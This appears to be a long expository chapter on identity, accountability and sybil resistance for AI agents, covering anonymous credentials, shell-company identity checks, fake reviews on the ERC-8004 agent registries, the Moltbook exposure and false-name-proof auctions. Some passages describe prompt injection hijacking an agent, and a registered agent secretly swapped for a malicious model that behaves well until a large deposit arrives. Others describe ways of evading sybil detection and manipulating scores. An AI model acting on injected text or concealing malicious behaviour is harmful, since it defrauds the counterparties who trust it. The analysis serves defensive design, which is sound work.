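The tenant who has left a violent husband wants to keep her name private, but her landlord wants to know that a real person is responsible for the rent. An anonymous credential can partly meet these needs. An issuer checks her passport and signs a credential, which her agent keeps. The agent then sends the landlord a proof that it holds a valid credential from that issuer, revealing only the facts she chooses, such as that she is over 18. The landlord can check the proof without seeing her name, and so knows that there is a real person behind the agent. But the landlord can't hold her to account unless someone is able to look up her name.

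*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national system that divides this route between two government bodies. A person proves her identity once to the Ministry of Public Security, which checks her face. The ministry gives the State Information Center, a body under China's economic planning agency, a reference number for her that doesn't reveal who she is. When she sets up an agent, the Center links the agent's public key to that number and issues a credential confirming that the agent belongs to a verified principal. The agent uses the credential to produce a new proof for each dealing that requires one, and the service it deals with keeps a record.

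The ministry can therefore connect the number with her name but knows nothing about the agent, while the Center can connect the number with the agent but doesn't know her name. If the agent commits fraud, a legal authority orders the Center to hand over the number and then the ministry to identify its owner. Her counterparties never see the number or her name.

The system's designers and operators wrote the paper, and they openly acknowledge its limits. Both bodies belong to the same state, which can identify anyone if it can compel both. It does not have to tell the person, and no overseer can currently combine the two bodies' logs to look for abuse. The paper appeared before the public launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026, and has no figures from actual use.

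He and colleagues compare two alternatives. Digital wallets like those the European Union is introducing let people decide what to reveal, which protects them from the state but also lets cheats reveal nothing. In a threshold scheme, a set number of trustees, say three out of five, must cooperate before anyone can learn a person's name. They concede that this is harder to abuse, but in practice, they add, the state would appoint the trustees. The best choice depends largely on whether the principal has more to fear from companies or from the state.

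The design also makes it harder for victims to get redress. A buyer who loses a deposit cannot trace the owner and must persuade a legal authority to do it. That may be worth doing for $60,000, but a buyer who loses $40 on an order of seals has almost no recourse. Repeat offenders benefit as well, because a shop that bans one agent won't recognise the next one from the same owner. The State Information Center could recognise it, since all of a person's agents share one reference number, and the Center can cut them all off if an authorised government agency formally asks.

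### What a valid credential leaves open

The simplest way to defeat an identity check is to pay somebody to pass it. A fraudster could give a student $200 to complete the face check and then run agents in the student's name. The credential would be genuine, and a court that traced it would find a student with no money who knew nothing about the valves. He and colleagues expect a black market in verified identities, because every earlier real-name registration scheme has produced one. Their system makes this fraud cheaper by verifying each person only once, so one student can cover any number of agents. Repeating the check for every agent would raise the fraudster's costs but would also annoy honest owners.

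The wrong person can also get hold of a key. Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could steal agents' IDs or exploit known weaknesses in certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for who owns a key. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) would tie each agent's key to particular hardware and cancel the credential if the hardware later fails a check. That would make the key much harder to copy but wouldn't prevent someone from hijacking the agent. If hidden text on a web page tricks Harlow's agent into selling valves for a dollar each, the agent will sign the sale with its genuine key. Harlow then has to rely on the limit in the grant.

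An owner can also replace the model after registering the agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who registers an honest agent, builds up a good reputation and then secretly swaps in a malicious model. Some identity schemes record a fingerprint of the model, but the owner declares it and nobody checks it against the model that is running. The paper proposes also recording how the agent normally behaves and looking for departures from it. That should catch a clumsy swap, but it will also raise false alarms when honest owners upgrade their models, and it could easily miss a replacement that behaves like the original until it receives a large enough deposit.

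Purpose is the hardest thing to certify. South and colleagues suggest that the user's token could include a summary of the agent's goal. *AIP* requires every agent that passes on authority to state why, and a verifier must reject a grant that leaves this field empty. But the verifier can only check that the field is filled in, so a fraudster who writes "to sell brass valves" will pass as easily as Harlow does. At best, the buyer can later use the false statement as evidence in court.

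The user's credential also gives no information about the company that built the agent. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that the companies that design, build and market agents are their "shadow principals", with "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete influence" over what an agent does, even as it supposedly acts for its user. Suppose the pump manufacturer's buying agent comes from a company that earns commission from certain valve sellers and has trained the agent to rank them a little higher. The manufacturer's signature is genuine and every link in the chain is valid, but neither the manufacturer nor the other sellers could learn about the commission from the chain.

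Lee thinks current agency law cannot deal adequately with such a party and should be adapted rather than abandoned. A sceptic could reply that influence does not make anyone a principal. In law, an agent acts on its principal's behalf and under its control, and the maker of a spreadsheet also shapes what its users decide without becoming a party to their contracts. That reply is fairly convincing for a developer whose model treats every valve seller alike, but much less so for one that takes a commission and can change the agent's behaviour overnight. Naming the developer in the agent's ID would help a little, because the other side would at least know whose interests to ask about.

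### Do the people who check identities actually check?

Every credential depends on somebody having checked a person or company at the start. The largest test of these checks looked at firms that set up companies for customers. International rules require these firms to collect proof of their customers' identity, so that investigators can trace a shell company to its real owner. For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers who wanted an untraceable company and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries. They randomly varied the customer's profile, so that some customers looked harmless while others resembled money launderers, corrupt officials or people financing terrorism.

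Of the replies, 48 per cent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent did not ask for any identity documents. The firms often did not react to obvious signs of crime, although possible links to terrorism put some of them off. Reminding firms of the rules did not make them more likely to comply. Offering them extra money to get round the rules made them less likely to ask for certified documents.

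*Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014) found that firms in tax havens obeyed the rules significantly more often than firms in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, despite the havens' worse reputations. A buyer that marks down every seller from a small Caribbean island and trusts every seller from an American state may therefore be ranking them backwards.

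The average firm also matters less than these percentages suggest, because a customer with something to hide can keep asking. If each reply has a 22 per cent chance of demanding no documents, and the replies are independent, the chance of at least one such offer in ten replies is

1 − 0.78¹⁰ ≈ 0.92

An AI agent could write to all 3,700 firms in an afternoon. Even if only one reply in a hundred were that careless, a fraudster who received 300 replies would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Checks on company formation therefore don't protect a buyer much unless nearly every firm makes them, or the buyer can tell which firm did the checking and how careful it is.

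The emails measured what firms were willing to offer, and some firms might have asked for documents before completing the paperwork. The figures also date from 2011 and 2012. Findley, Haberly and colleagues (2022) report that the team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, for a total of more than 12,000 requests, and compared the results with changes in countries' rules.

A shell company that takes deposits normally needs a bank account, so banks are a second place to catch it. Findley and colleagues set up a dozen real companies around the world and used them to approach banks. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2025), in *Banking Bad?*, found that banks took some notice when a company came from a riskier country, though the effect was small, and that the prospect of more revenue did little to sway them. Banks thus seem harder to tempt with money than company formation firms, but a suspicious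 background doesn't seem to deter them much.

A government register of owners could make the buyer less dependent on either. The United States created one and then largely abandoned it. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to combat crimes committed through anonymous shell companies, and from January 2024 tens of millions of companies had to report their beneficial owners, the people who really own or control them. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) explains that the government lifted the duty from American companies in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent on 14 August 2026. Reuters' *Trump administration finalizes ownership reporting exemption for US firms* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as calling the duty a "burdensome reporting requirement for millions of law-abiding business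 owners". FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, has also announced it will delete the information Americans had already reported.

Some companies formed abroad and registered to do business in an American state must still report their owners, but only the owners who are not American. The change does not immediately affect the pump manufacturer, because ordinary traders could never search the register. But if the deposits disappear, an investigator who traces forty selling agents to forty Delaware companies will no longer find the owners' names in a federal database, and will have to ask the banks and the firms that set the companies up.

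## Telling whether many counterparties are really one

The pump manufacturer would gain a lot from knowing whether its forty similar sellers have the same owner, even if it never learned who that owner was. Credentials may not show this, because an owner can pay other people to obtain them. The manufacturer can instead look for signs of common control, for example by checking who paid to set up the sellers and when the sellers act. Public blockchains are a good place to test this approach because anyone can read the payments and reviews on them.

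Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the first such test across several blockchains in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, a study of ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard for public registries of agents. They give strong evidence that most reviewers share a source of money with other reviewers, but it is much less certain whether those reviewers are fake.

### What the registries contain

ERC-8004 has three registries. In the identity registry, an owner creates a token representing the agent and can link it to a file describing the agent's services. In the reputation registry, anyone with a wallet, which is an account on the blockchain, can rate an agent by posting a number and two labels. An agent's owner and authorised operators may not rate it, but the rule applies to wallets, so an owner can get round it by opening another. The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work,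 but nobody had deployed it on these chains when the study ended.

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and review on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May, covering 173,473 agents. Their main results are:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file listing a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
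| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviews from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of lifting a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations were close to empty. Across the three chains, about 7 per cent had a valid file that listed a service, and a listing doesn't prove that the service works. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a separate study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that also found many registrations and little activity. Registrations have still kept growing, and *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) puts the total across blockchain markets at more than 550,000 by October.

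Counting the wallets that hold these agents is a poor way to count their owners. On Ethereum, 1 per cent of wallets hold 58.5 per cent of the agents, but some of those wallets may belong to platforms that register agents for their customers. On Base, an account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 agents and passed 6,909 of them on to separate addresses. On BNB Smart Chain, the agents are spread over many wallets, yet 49,187 agents, nearly all of them on that chain, share the description "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation". They could belong to one owner with a great many wallets, or to different owners who used a popular template. The pump manufacturer faces the same difficulty in working out how many owners are behind its forty sellers.

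### Following the first payment

A new wallet normally needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay transaction fees, so somebody has to send it the first coins. Xiong and colleagues looked up who sent each reviewer's first coins. If that funder was also a reviewer, they looked up its funder, and so on until they reached a root. They grouped all reviewers with the same root. They also linked groups across chains, so if one wallet was the first to fund one reviewer on Ethereum and another on Base, both reviewers belonged to the same group.

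This rule flagged about 454 reviewers on Ethereum, 45 on BNB Smart Chain and 2,784 on Base. Xiong and colleagues then deleted all the flagged reviews. On Base, this left 24,822 of the 28,592 rated agents (86.8 per cent) with no reviews. Another table in the same paper gives slightly different results for this step, including 89.4 per cent for Base, so the percentages are approximate.

Some of the groups look very suspicious. On Ethereum, nine wallets with one funder wrote 90 reviews of three agents. The published ratios imply that every wallet rated all three, usually more than once, and 89 per cent of the scores were 100. On Base, eighty wallets seem unlikely to belong to independent customers. Each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and seventy-nine never made another transaction. Fifty-six followed the same sequence of eight transactions, then ten reviews in a row, then nothing.

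Other groups are harder to explain as fraud. On BNB Smart Chain, twenty wallets with one funder wrote 21,863 reviews, about three-quarters of all the reviews on the chain. They posted 6,295 of them within 24 hours, so the reviewing was obviously automated. But 73 per cent of the scores were 70, an odd score for someone paying for promotion. Where agents on this chain also had reviews from unflagged wallets, deleting the flagged reviews typically raised the agents' scores by about nine points. An automated rating service seems at least as likely as a promotional campaign. On Base, flagged reviewers had rated 98.5 per cent of the reviewed agents that had no description file, and there is little point in promoting an agent that offers nothing.

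Ethereum has the smallest share of flagged reviews but the best evidence of deliberate inflation. Flagged reviewers rated 81 per cent of the reviewed agents that listed a service, compared with 9 per cent of those with no file. Among agents that listed a service and also had other reviews, the flagged reviews raised the typical score by 15.9 points. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if sellers were promoting agents that customers might hire.

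A buyer who is counting opinions can mostly ignore the motive, because twenty wallets that belong to an honest rating service still provide one opinion. But the motive matters a great deal if the buyer would refuse to deal with an agent because somebody flagged its reviewers.

### What it costs to move a score

Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and its owner adds k ratings of 100. The new average is (nm + 100k) / (n + k), which reaches a threshold τ when

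k ≥ n(τ − m) / (100 − τ)

Xiong and colleagues use a threshold of 90. An agent with one rating of 80 needs one fake rating to reach it, since 1 × 10 / 10 = 1. The median agent on each chain also needs only one, because most agents have very few ratings. Manipulation costs more when an agent has a long record, but it is still cheap. An agent with 1,000 ratings that average 50 would need 4,000 fake ones, which at the median fee would cost $10.80 on Base or $220 on Ethereum. Both sums are small for an owner who hopes to collect the pump manufacturer's $60,000 in deposits.

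This calculation assumes that nobody can post a rating above 100, but the deployed registry allows almost any number. A single rating of

(n + 1)τ − nm

moves the average to whatever target the attacker chooses. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring it down to zero. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, in an earlier draft of the standard, limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required the agent's side to authorise each reviewer. That would have stopped rivals from sinking an agent's score, but an owner could still have authorised its own sybils, as the draft admits.

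Readers of the registry can protect themselves against absurd values by using the median, which Xiong and colleagues recommend along with a trimmed average. The median doesn't help much against large numbers of cheap reviews. An attacker would need 1,553 ratings to control the median of that most-reviewed agent, which would cost about $4 on Base. One wallet on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times, so the attacker would need Sybils only if readers counted each wallet once.

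The amounts at stake in this market are also small. Among agents on Base with payments that Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median agent had received $0.70 through x402. That is 259 times the cost of moving its score, so the fees don't deter manipulation. But the comparison doesn't show that manipulation is profitable, because it uses what the agent had earned rather than what a better score would add, and few people would run a fraud for $0.70. The incomes are probably somewhat understated, because Xiong and colleagues left out payments that went through shared wallets or escrow accounts, which hold money until the work is done.

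### When strangers share a funder

Many people buy their first coins on an exchange, which sends them from a wallet that serves thousands of customers. Suppose 600 honest strangers review agents, and half of them got their first coins from ten such wallets. Each wallet would have funded an average of thirty reviewers. Nearly all 300 would share a funder with another reviewer, so the rule would flag about half of the honest reviewers.

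Platforms create the same problem when they pay their users' fees. Ethereum's draft suggests that applications could cover the cost of posting feedback to make reviewing easier. A platform that did this by sending each new user a few cents would be the first funder of all those users.

The only safeguard Xiong and colleagues state is to ignore funders that are smart contracts (blockchain programs that can hold and send money), because these often serve many unrelated people. But exchanges usually pay out from ordinary wallets, which stay in the analysis. The paper describes no step for removing exchange wallets and reports no false-positive rate. The safeguard also makes the main rule miss some obvious sybils, such as the eighty wallets on Base that behaved almost identically and got their money through a smart contract. Xiong and colleagues found these only in a separate check that traced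 the contract's payments to the person or program operating it.

Xiong and colleagues write in their summary that the flagged reviewers "exhibit coordinated Sybil behavior", but when describing their method they call the groups only candidates for coordinated campaigns. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, and Zhang and colleagues, who propose a payment system meant to withstand sybils, use it when they describe these results in detail.

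A careful owner could easily avoid the rule by funding each wallet separately from several exchanges, on different days and in different amounts, and having each wallet review some unrelated agents too. If investigators keep exchange wallets in the analysis, they can't tell these sybils from the exchanges' innocent customers. If they remove the exchange wallets, the sybils look unrelated. At $1 a withdrawal, funding forty wallets would cost $40. Few owners had reason to do this in early 2026, when the registry applied no penalty for sharing a funder. If marketplaces start to impose one, the groups that are now easy to find will probably become much rarer, even though the sybils remain.

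Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), staff at the exchange Binance, had a better way to check their results. *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* studies an airdrop, a giveaway of tokens that tempts people to pose as many recipients. Binance took back the rewards from suspicious addresses and let their holders appeal. The researchers counted an address as a confirmed sybil only if its holder did not appeal or lost the appeal. Unlike Xiong and colleagues, they removed exchange wallets from the data. They kept payments that smart contracts had distributed, because sybil owners often use such contracts.

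They then trained a detector on 193,701 addresses, including 23,240 confirmed sybils. The detector uses the timing, size and pattern of payments. Sybil addresses tend to receive their first coins shortly before an airdrop, join it almost at once and then become inactive. One central wallet often pays them all. More than 90% of the addresses the detector flagged were sybils, and it caught more than 90% of the sybils. Liu and colleagues object that methods without confirmed cases rely on cut-offs chosen by rough experience and give results that nobody can verify. Xiong and colleagues' method has no confirmed cases.

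Even a detector this good can be wrong about most of the addresses it flags in a market with fewer sybils. If both rates were exactly nine in ten on those addresses, the detector would miss 2,324 sybils and wrongly flag 2,324 honest addresses, or about 1.4 per cent of the honest ones. Sybils made up 12 per cent of that population. If they made up only 1 per cent of a market of 100,000 addresses, the same detector would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag about 1,350. Some labels may also be wrong, since an innocent person who lost a small reward might not have bothered to appeal.

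Hop Protocol, a service for moving tokens between blockchains, invited the public to hunt for sybils, and some later projects used its list to disqualify the same addresses. *Fighting Sybils in Airdrops* (2022) argues that this was inappropriate, and that one can hardly be sure an account is a sybil without similar sequences of actions and regular transfers. Copying a list also spreads its errors to places where the people on it may have no chance to appeal.

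### Why proof of payment did not help

Trusting only reviews that come with proof of a purchase would help only if someone checked the proof. ERC-8004 has an optional field for it, but Xiong and colleagues explain that nobody checks the field, so a reviewer can put anything in it. Their rule flagged 92.6 per cent of the 770 reviews on Base that used the field, the same share as among Base reviews with no evidence of any dealing.

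Xiong and colleagues found 669 reviews on Base that gave the serial number of an x402 payment as proof, and they could match each number to a real payment. But in 668 of these cases the money went to one escrow account, which a platform uses for all its jobs. The payment doesn't record which job it is for, so an outsider can't tell whether the reviewer paid the agent it rated or a different one. Xiong and colleagues want the registry to check that the reviewer's money went to the rated agent's own wallet, but honest customers would fail that check too as long as the platform pays its agents this way.

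The identical rates also raise doubts about the rule, because one might expect a rule that was good at picking out fakes to flag fewer of the reviews that came with real payments. The published figures fit two explanations. Owners may have been paying for reviews of their own agents, in which case the rule was right. Or the platform may have given its customers' wallets their first coins, which would mean that many of the 713 flagged reviews came from real customers.

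Payment histories are not much more help. Only 6.2 per cent of reviewers on Base had ever sent the kind of digital-dollar payment that x402 uses, which suggests that few of them had bought anything from an agent. But reviewers who tried a free agent or paid in some other way would also have no such payment on record.

Even a verified payment from reviewer to agent doesn't prove that they have different owners, because an owner can pay its own agent and get the money back, less any fees. If a platform kept 1 per cent, an owner could buy forty $10 jobs from itself and post forty reviews with genuine receipts for $4 in fees. Requiring receipts would still be worthwhile where jobs are large or fees are high, since the owner would lose more on each review.

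### What Moltbook's own records showed

In late January 2026, the security company Wiz found a key in the public code of Moltbook, a social network for agents. The key opened the site's entire database, so investigators could see who owned which agents. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Wiz told Moltbook, which closed the security holes within hours.

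Moltbook's records are stronger evidence of common ownership than a shared funder, because the platform had linked the agents to accounts. They still don't give an exact number of people, since one person could open several accounts. The average also doesn't show whether most owners had dozens of agents or a few had hundreds of thousands. The records couldn't prove who was operating an agent either, because the exposed database held a key for every agent, and anyone who found the database could have posted as any of them.

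Wiz also found that anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop, and that people could pretend to be agents when they posted. Owning 88 agents was not in itself cheating, but the harm came from counting each agent as a separate participant, as many people did when they marvelled at the site's apparent society of AIs.

Outsiders learned the true ratio only because of a security failure, but a platform could publish such figures on purpose. If a marketplace listed the number of other agents on each seller's account, the pump manufacturer would learn most of what it wants to know without seeing any names. Owners would respond by opening more accounts, so the figure would be only as reliable as the marketplace's checks on who opens them.

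### Counting principals instead of addresses

Xiong and colleagues recommend capping the influence of each funder and each group of linked reviewers. They would also tie influence to something costly or verifiable, such as a deposit, a payment or a checked identity. The aim is to limit what each principal can contribute, however many addresses it uses.

An agent might have ten independent ratings that average 60 and forty ratings of 100 from reviewers who share a funder. The plain average is 92. It falls to about 64 if the buyer counts the forty as one rating, and to 60 if the buyer deletes them. But if the forty reviewers are honest and share a funder only because they use the same exchange, 92 is right and both corrections are far too low. When an agent has no other reviews, which is the usual case on Base, counting the group as one rating does less damage than deleting it, because the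 buyer still has some evidence to use.

A buyer can also discount a group without being sure that it has one owner. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that one owner wrote all forty reviews, and that otherwise the reviewers are independent. The errors in any two reviews then have a correlation of 0.1, and by the earlier formula for related quotes the forty are worth about eight independent reviews. At 30 per cent they are worth about three. Fairly mild suspicion therefore justifies most of the discount, and stronger proof adds little. The formula assumes that an owner's reviews are no more biased than a customer's, so it discounts them too little.

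The valve sellers need closer attention because the buyer is deciding where to send money as well as whose opinion to count. If one wallet had funded all forty, they might have one owner, or they might be separate distributors whose software supplier pays its clients' fees. The destination of earlier buyers' deposits would be more revealing. A supplier has no obvious reason to collect its clients' deposits, so if the money went from the forty payment addresses to a single wallet that did not belong to an exchange or an escrow service, the sellers would very probably have one owner.

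## Trading safely when identities cannot be checked

If one owner funds each seller's wallet separately and collects deposits at forty unconnected addresses, the pump manufacturer will have little evidence that its forty sellers share an owner. The manufacturer could still trade safely under rules that gave owners no advantage from using extra names. Economists and computer scientists have looked for such rules for over twenty-five years and have proved that some of the most attractive ones cannot exist.

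### Why tests cannot rule out sybils

In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) asked how a computer could tell whether two strangers on a network are really two if no trusted authority vouches for them. They can prove it only by doing something that one of them could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. In one such puzzle, the tester sends each claimed identity a random number y and asks for numbers x and z that, when combined with y and put through a scrambling function, give a result ending in n binary zeros. The only way to find x and z is trial and error, and each extra zero doubles the work, but the tester can check an answer instantly.

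Suppose the manufacturer gives each of its fifty sellers a puzzle that takes the weakest honest seller's computer an hour to solve. An owner with forty times as much computing power can solve forty puzzles in that hour. In general, an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ρ participants. If the manufacturer tests the sellers one after another, even a slow computer can pass as any number of sellers.

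Letting accepted names vouch for new ones makes the problem worse, because if ten vouchers are enough, an attacker who can pass as ten participants can vouch for an unlimited number of others. If 1,000 honest participants run their tests at different times, an attacker with the weakest computer on the network can get 100 names accepted by presenting a different one to each group of ten.

Tests therefore work only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests everyone at once, and a new name needs more vouchers than there are cheats. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for large networks, and they are even less realistic now that anyone can rent a thousand computers for an hour. The alternative is an authority that gives each party one identity, but *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no way for the authority to prevent a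 party from getting two. In practice somebody has to check by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive.

### Where trust starts

A market could score its members by who trusts whom instead of counting them. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved that this fails if the scoring rule is symmetric, meaning that scores depend only on the pattern of ratings and not on the names in it. PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, is symmetric.

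In the proof, the owner of the worst-rated seller copies the whole network by creating one sybil for every member of the market and having the sybils rate one another exactly as the real members do. The sybil that imitates the best seller has the same position in the copy as the best seller has in the real network, so a symmetric rule must give them the same score. The worst seller's owner then has a name that ties for first place. Loiseau (2016) adds in the lecture slides *Network Economics* that no symmetric rule can stop owners from improving their rank, even if each may create only one extra name.

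A buyer can avoid this result by measuring trust from a fixed starting point, such as itself. The copied network is then worthless, because no chain of trust leads from the buyer to it. One such rule treats each statement of trust as a pipe with limited capacity and scores a seller by the maximum flow, which is the most trust that could pass from the buyer to the seller through all the pipes together. Sybils cannot raise their owner's score under this rule, but a seller can still overtake a rival by cutting off trust that reached the rival through it. A rule called PathRank prevents both kinds of manipulation. It scores a seller by the single best chain of trust from the buyer, and inserting more names into a chain only makes it longer.

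What can be proved impossible depends partly on definitions. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues showed that another well-known impossibility result does not hold under a more rigorous definition of what an attacker gains. Other designers accept that sybils will get in and try to limit the damage. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) does this by reducing the value of contributions that look like the work of sybils.

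Measuring from a starting point has two drawbacks. Buyers no longer share one public score, and a seller that nobody in the buyer's circle has dealt with gets no score.

### Why honest newcomers have to pay

Reputation keeps traders honest because it lets strangers punish a cheat. Loiseau states the conditions for honest trading in terms of a discount factor, which measures how much a trader values a gain in the next round compared with the same gain now. If fifty traders meet in random pairs and each remembers only its own dealings, the threat of retaliation keeps them honest only if the discount factor is at least about 0.99. If they can all see everyone's record, 0.5 is enough.

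When new names are free, a cheat can escape punishment by coming back as a newcomer. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies this problem with a simple game. Two players who cooperate gain 1 each. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gains 2 and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Players with permanent names can keep cooperation going by cheating only those who have just misbehaved, but this punishment no longer works when names are free.

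One solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players who cheat them. Few players will then abandon an identity with a good reputation, because they would have to start again as newcomers and be cheated. But honest newcomers are cheated too, and each such meeting produces a joint gain of 1, instead of the 2 produced when both players cooperate.

Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large group where players occasionally make mistakes, or a few are malicious, no stable arrangement produces substantially more cooperation than dues do. In theory the players could avoid dues by agreeing that everyone will cheat for ever after the first offence, but then a single typing mistake would end cooperation permanently.

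A worked example shows how large the dues may have to be. Suppose honest trade earns a seller $5 a round, cheating earns $30 but ruins the name, and the discount factor is 0.9. Every new name costs d, whether as a fee or as losses from bad terms. An honest seller pays d once and earns $5 a round from then on, which is worth 5 / (1 − 0.9) = $50 today. A serial cheat pays d and takes $30 in every round. Honesty pays when

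50 − d ≥ 300 − 10d

so d must be at least 250 / 9, or about $27.80. An honest newcomer therefore gives up more than half of everything it will ever earn, because other people might be cheats. If cheating earned more than $50, d would have to exceed $50 and no honest seller would join.

Charging a fee for a name is less wasteful than requiring a tedious registration process, because the fee passes to another party while the time spent registering is lost. But a fee shuts out small traders. A seller who could earn only $2 a round would have a business worth $20 and could not afford the fee.

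A refundable deposit from the seller burdens honest traders less, because a seller that leaves the market honestly gets its money back and loses only the use of it in the meantime. Suppose the discount factor reflects a one-in-ten chance that the seller leaves after each round. A deposit of $25 is then enough, since a cheat would net $30 − $25 = $5 a round, no more than an honest seller.

This arrangement requires somebody to decide who cheated, and it does nothing about names that are never used to cheat anyone directly. An owner could put up $1,000 in deposits for forty names, post a matching quote under each, and later get the full $1,000 back. Deposits therefore protect buyers much better against default than against being misled about the market.

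### How splitting beats ordinary rules

Under some rules, a trader can gain by using extra names even if everyone delivers what they promised. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction charges each winner the value that the other bidders lose because that winner took part. If every bidder has one name, no bidder can do better than bidding what the goods are worth to them, and the goods go to whoever values them most. *The effect of false-name bids in combinatorial auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2004) showed that neither result is guaranteed when bidders can use several names.

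Say the pump manufacturer auctions two old lathes, and one workshop bids $10,000 for the pair. A second workshop values the pair at $8,000. If it bid honestly, it would lose, and the first would pay $8,000. Instead it enters under two names and bids $9,000 for one lathe under each. The two bids total $18,000, which beats $10,000, so each name wins a lathe.

Without the first name's bid, the rival would take both lathes, and the other bidders' best result would be 10. With it, they get 9, which is the second name's bid. The first name pays the difference, 10 − 9 = 1, and the second name pays 1 for the same reason. The workshop pays a total of 2 for lathes it values at 8. The manufacturer receives 2 instead of 8, and the lathes go to the bidder who values them less.

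Rules for sharing gains have the same weakness. The Shapley value, a standard way to divide the gains from joint work, pays each party the average value it adds when it joins, taken over every possible order of joining. Suppose a distributor and a shipping firm can earn 12 together and nothing apart. Whoever joins second adds the whole 12, so each gets 6. Now suppose the distributor presents itself as three agents, one for stock, one for packing and one for paperwork, and all three are necessary. The last to join still adds the whole 12, but each of the four parties is last in a quarter of the orders, so each gets 3. The distributor collects 9 and the shipping firm gets 3, although neither has changed what it contributes.

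This kind of splitting can be hard to object to, since many agents already hand parts of a job to specialised sub-agents. Yokoo worked with the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and others on rules for sharing gains among anonymous agents, based on the skills a job needs rather than the number of names taking part. This removes the reward for inventing an extra participant, but somebody has to know which skills the job needs.

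### What false-name-proof rules cost

A rule is false-name-proof if nobody gains by taking part under several names. Yokoo and colleagues proved that no false-name-proof auction for combinations of goods can always give the goods to those who value them most.

The lathe example shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose the two bids of 9 come from two real workshops that each need one lathe. An efficient auction must sell to them, because their total of 18 is more than 10. Either workshop would still win with any bid above 1, since the other's 9 would bring the total past 10. If the auction charged a winner more than 1, that winner could save money by bidding less, so honest bidding would no longer be best. Each workshop must therefore pay 1, and a single workshop bidding under two names pays the same price per lathe.

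The manufacturer could sell the lathes only as a pair. The workshop's second name would then be useless, and the rival would win the pair for 8. But if two separate workshops really were willing to pay 9 each, the lathes would go to a bidder who values them at 10, even though the workshops value them at 18 in total. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) describes an auction that sometimes sells goods separately and still gives no reward for false names. It does not guarantee the best result, but in simulations it did better than always selling everything together.

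The loss can be small when the goods are identical. *A robust open ascending-price multi-unit auction protocol against false-name bids* (2005) describes a rising-price auction in which honest bidding remains an equilibrium, and the gains in simulations came close to the maximum. *Characterizing False-name-proof Allocation Rules in Combinatorial Auctions* (Todo, Iwasaki and colleagues, 2009) identifies the condition that all false-name-proof auctions satisfy, called subadditivity. Roughly, buying goods under separate names must never be cheaper than buying them under one. The VCG auction breaks this condition in the lathe example, where the pair costs 10 under one name and 2 under two.

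False names do far more damage to voting. Conitzer studied votes between two options in which people can cast extra votes under false names. He proved in 2008 that, among rules that treat both options equally and give nobody a reason to cheat or stay at home, the best one chooses an option if every vote favours it and otherwise tosses a coin. Even a result of 999 votes to 1 would be decided by a coin toss. Agents that want to pool their opinions of a seller therefore need some limit on names, because no way of counting votes can replace one.

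### One name per person

The most direct way to limit identities is to allow each person only one. *Is-A-Person Credentials* (1993) suggested that cryptography could let people prove they have only one while using a pseudonym. Ford and Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties", where people meet in person and each leaves with one online persona. If all the parties take place at the same time, nobody can attend two. This meets Douceur's conditions well, because the parties test everyone at once on a resource people have in equal amounts, one body each.

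Schemes like this are called proof of personhood, and they work poorly for AI agents. An agent cannot attend a party, and its owner may have good reasons to run fifty agents. A rule of one agent per person would stop an honest distributor from giving each customer its own sales agent. It would also favour large companies, since a firm with 10,000 employees could borrow their identities. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) add in *Anduin* that a buyer can learn nothing about the quality of the service from such a credential.

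A better design would let one person run many agents but make all of them show the same mark. Friedman and Resnick propose something close to this, which they call a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. An issuer gives each person a single pseudonym for each market, unconnected to their real name. A cheat cannot start again under a new pseudonym in the same market, but a patient who speaks openly in a health forum has a different pseudonym in a chess club. If forty valve sellers had to show their owner's pseudonym for the valve market, the manufacturer could see whether they were all one party without learning who that party was.

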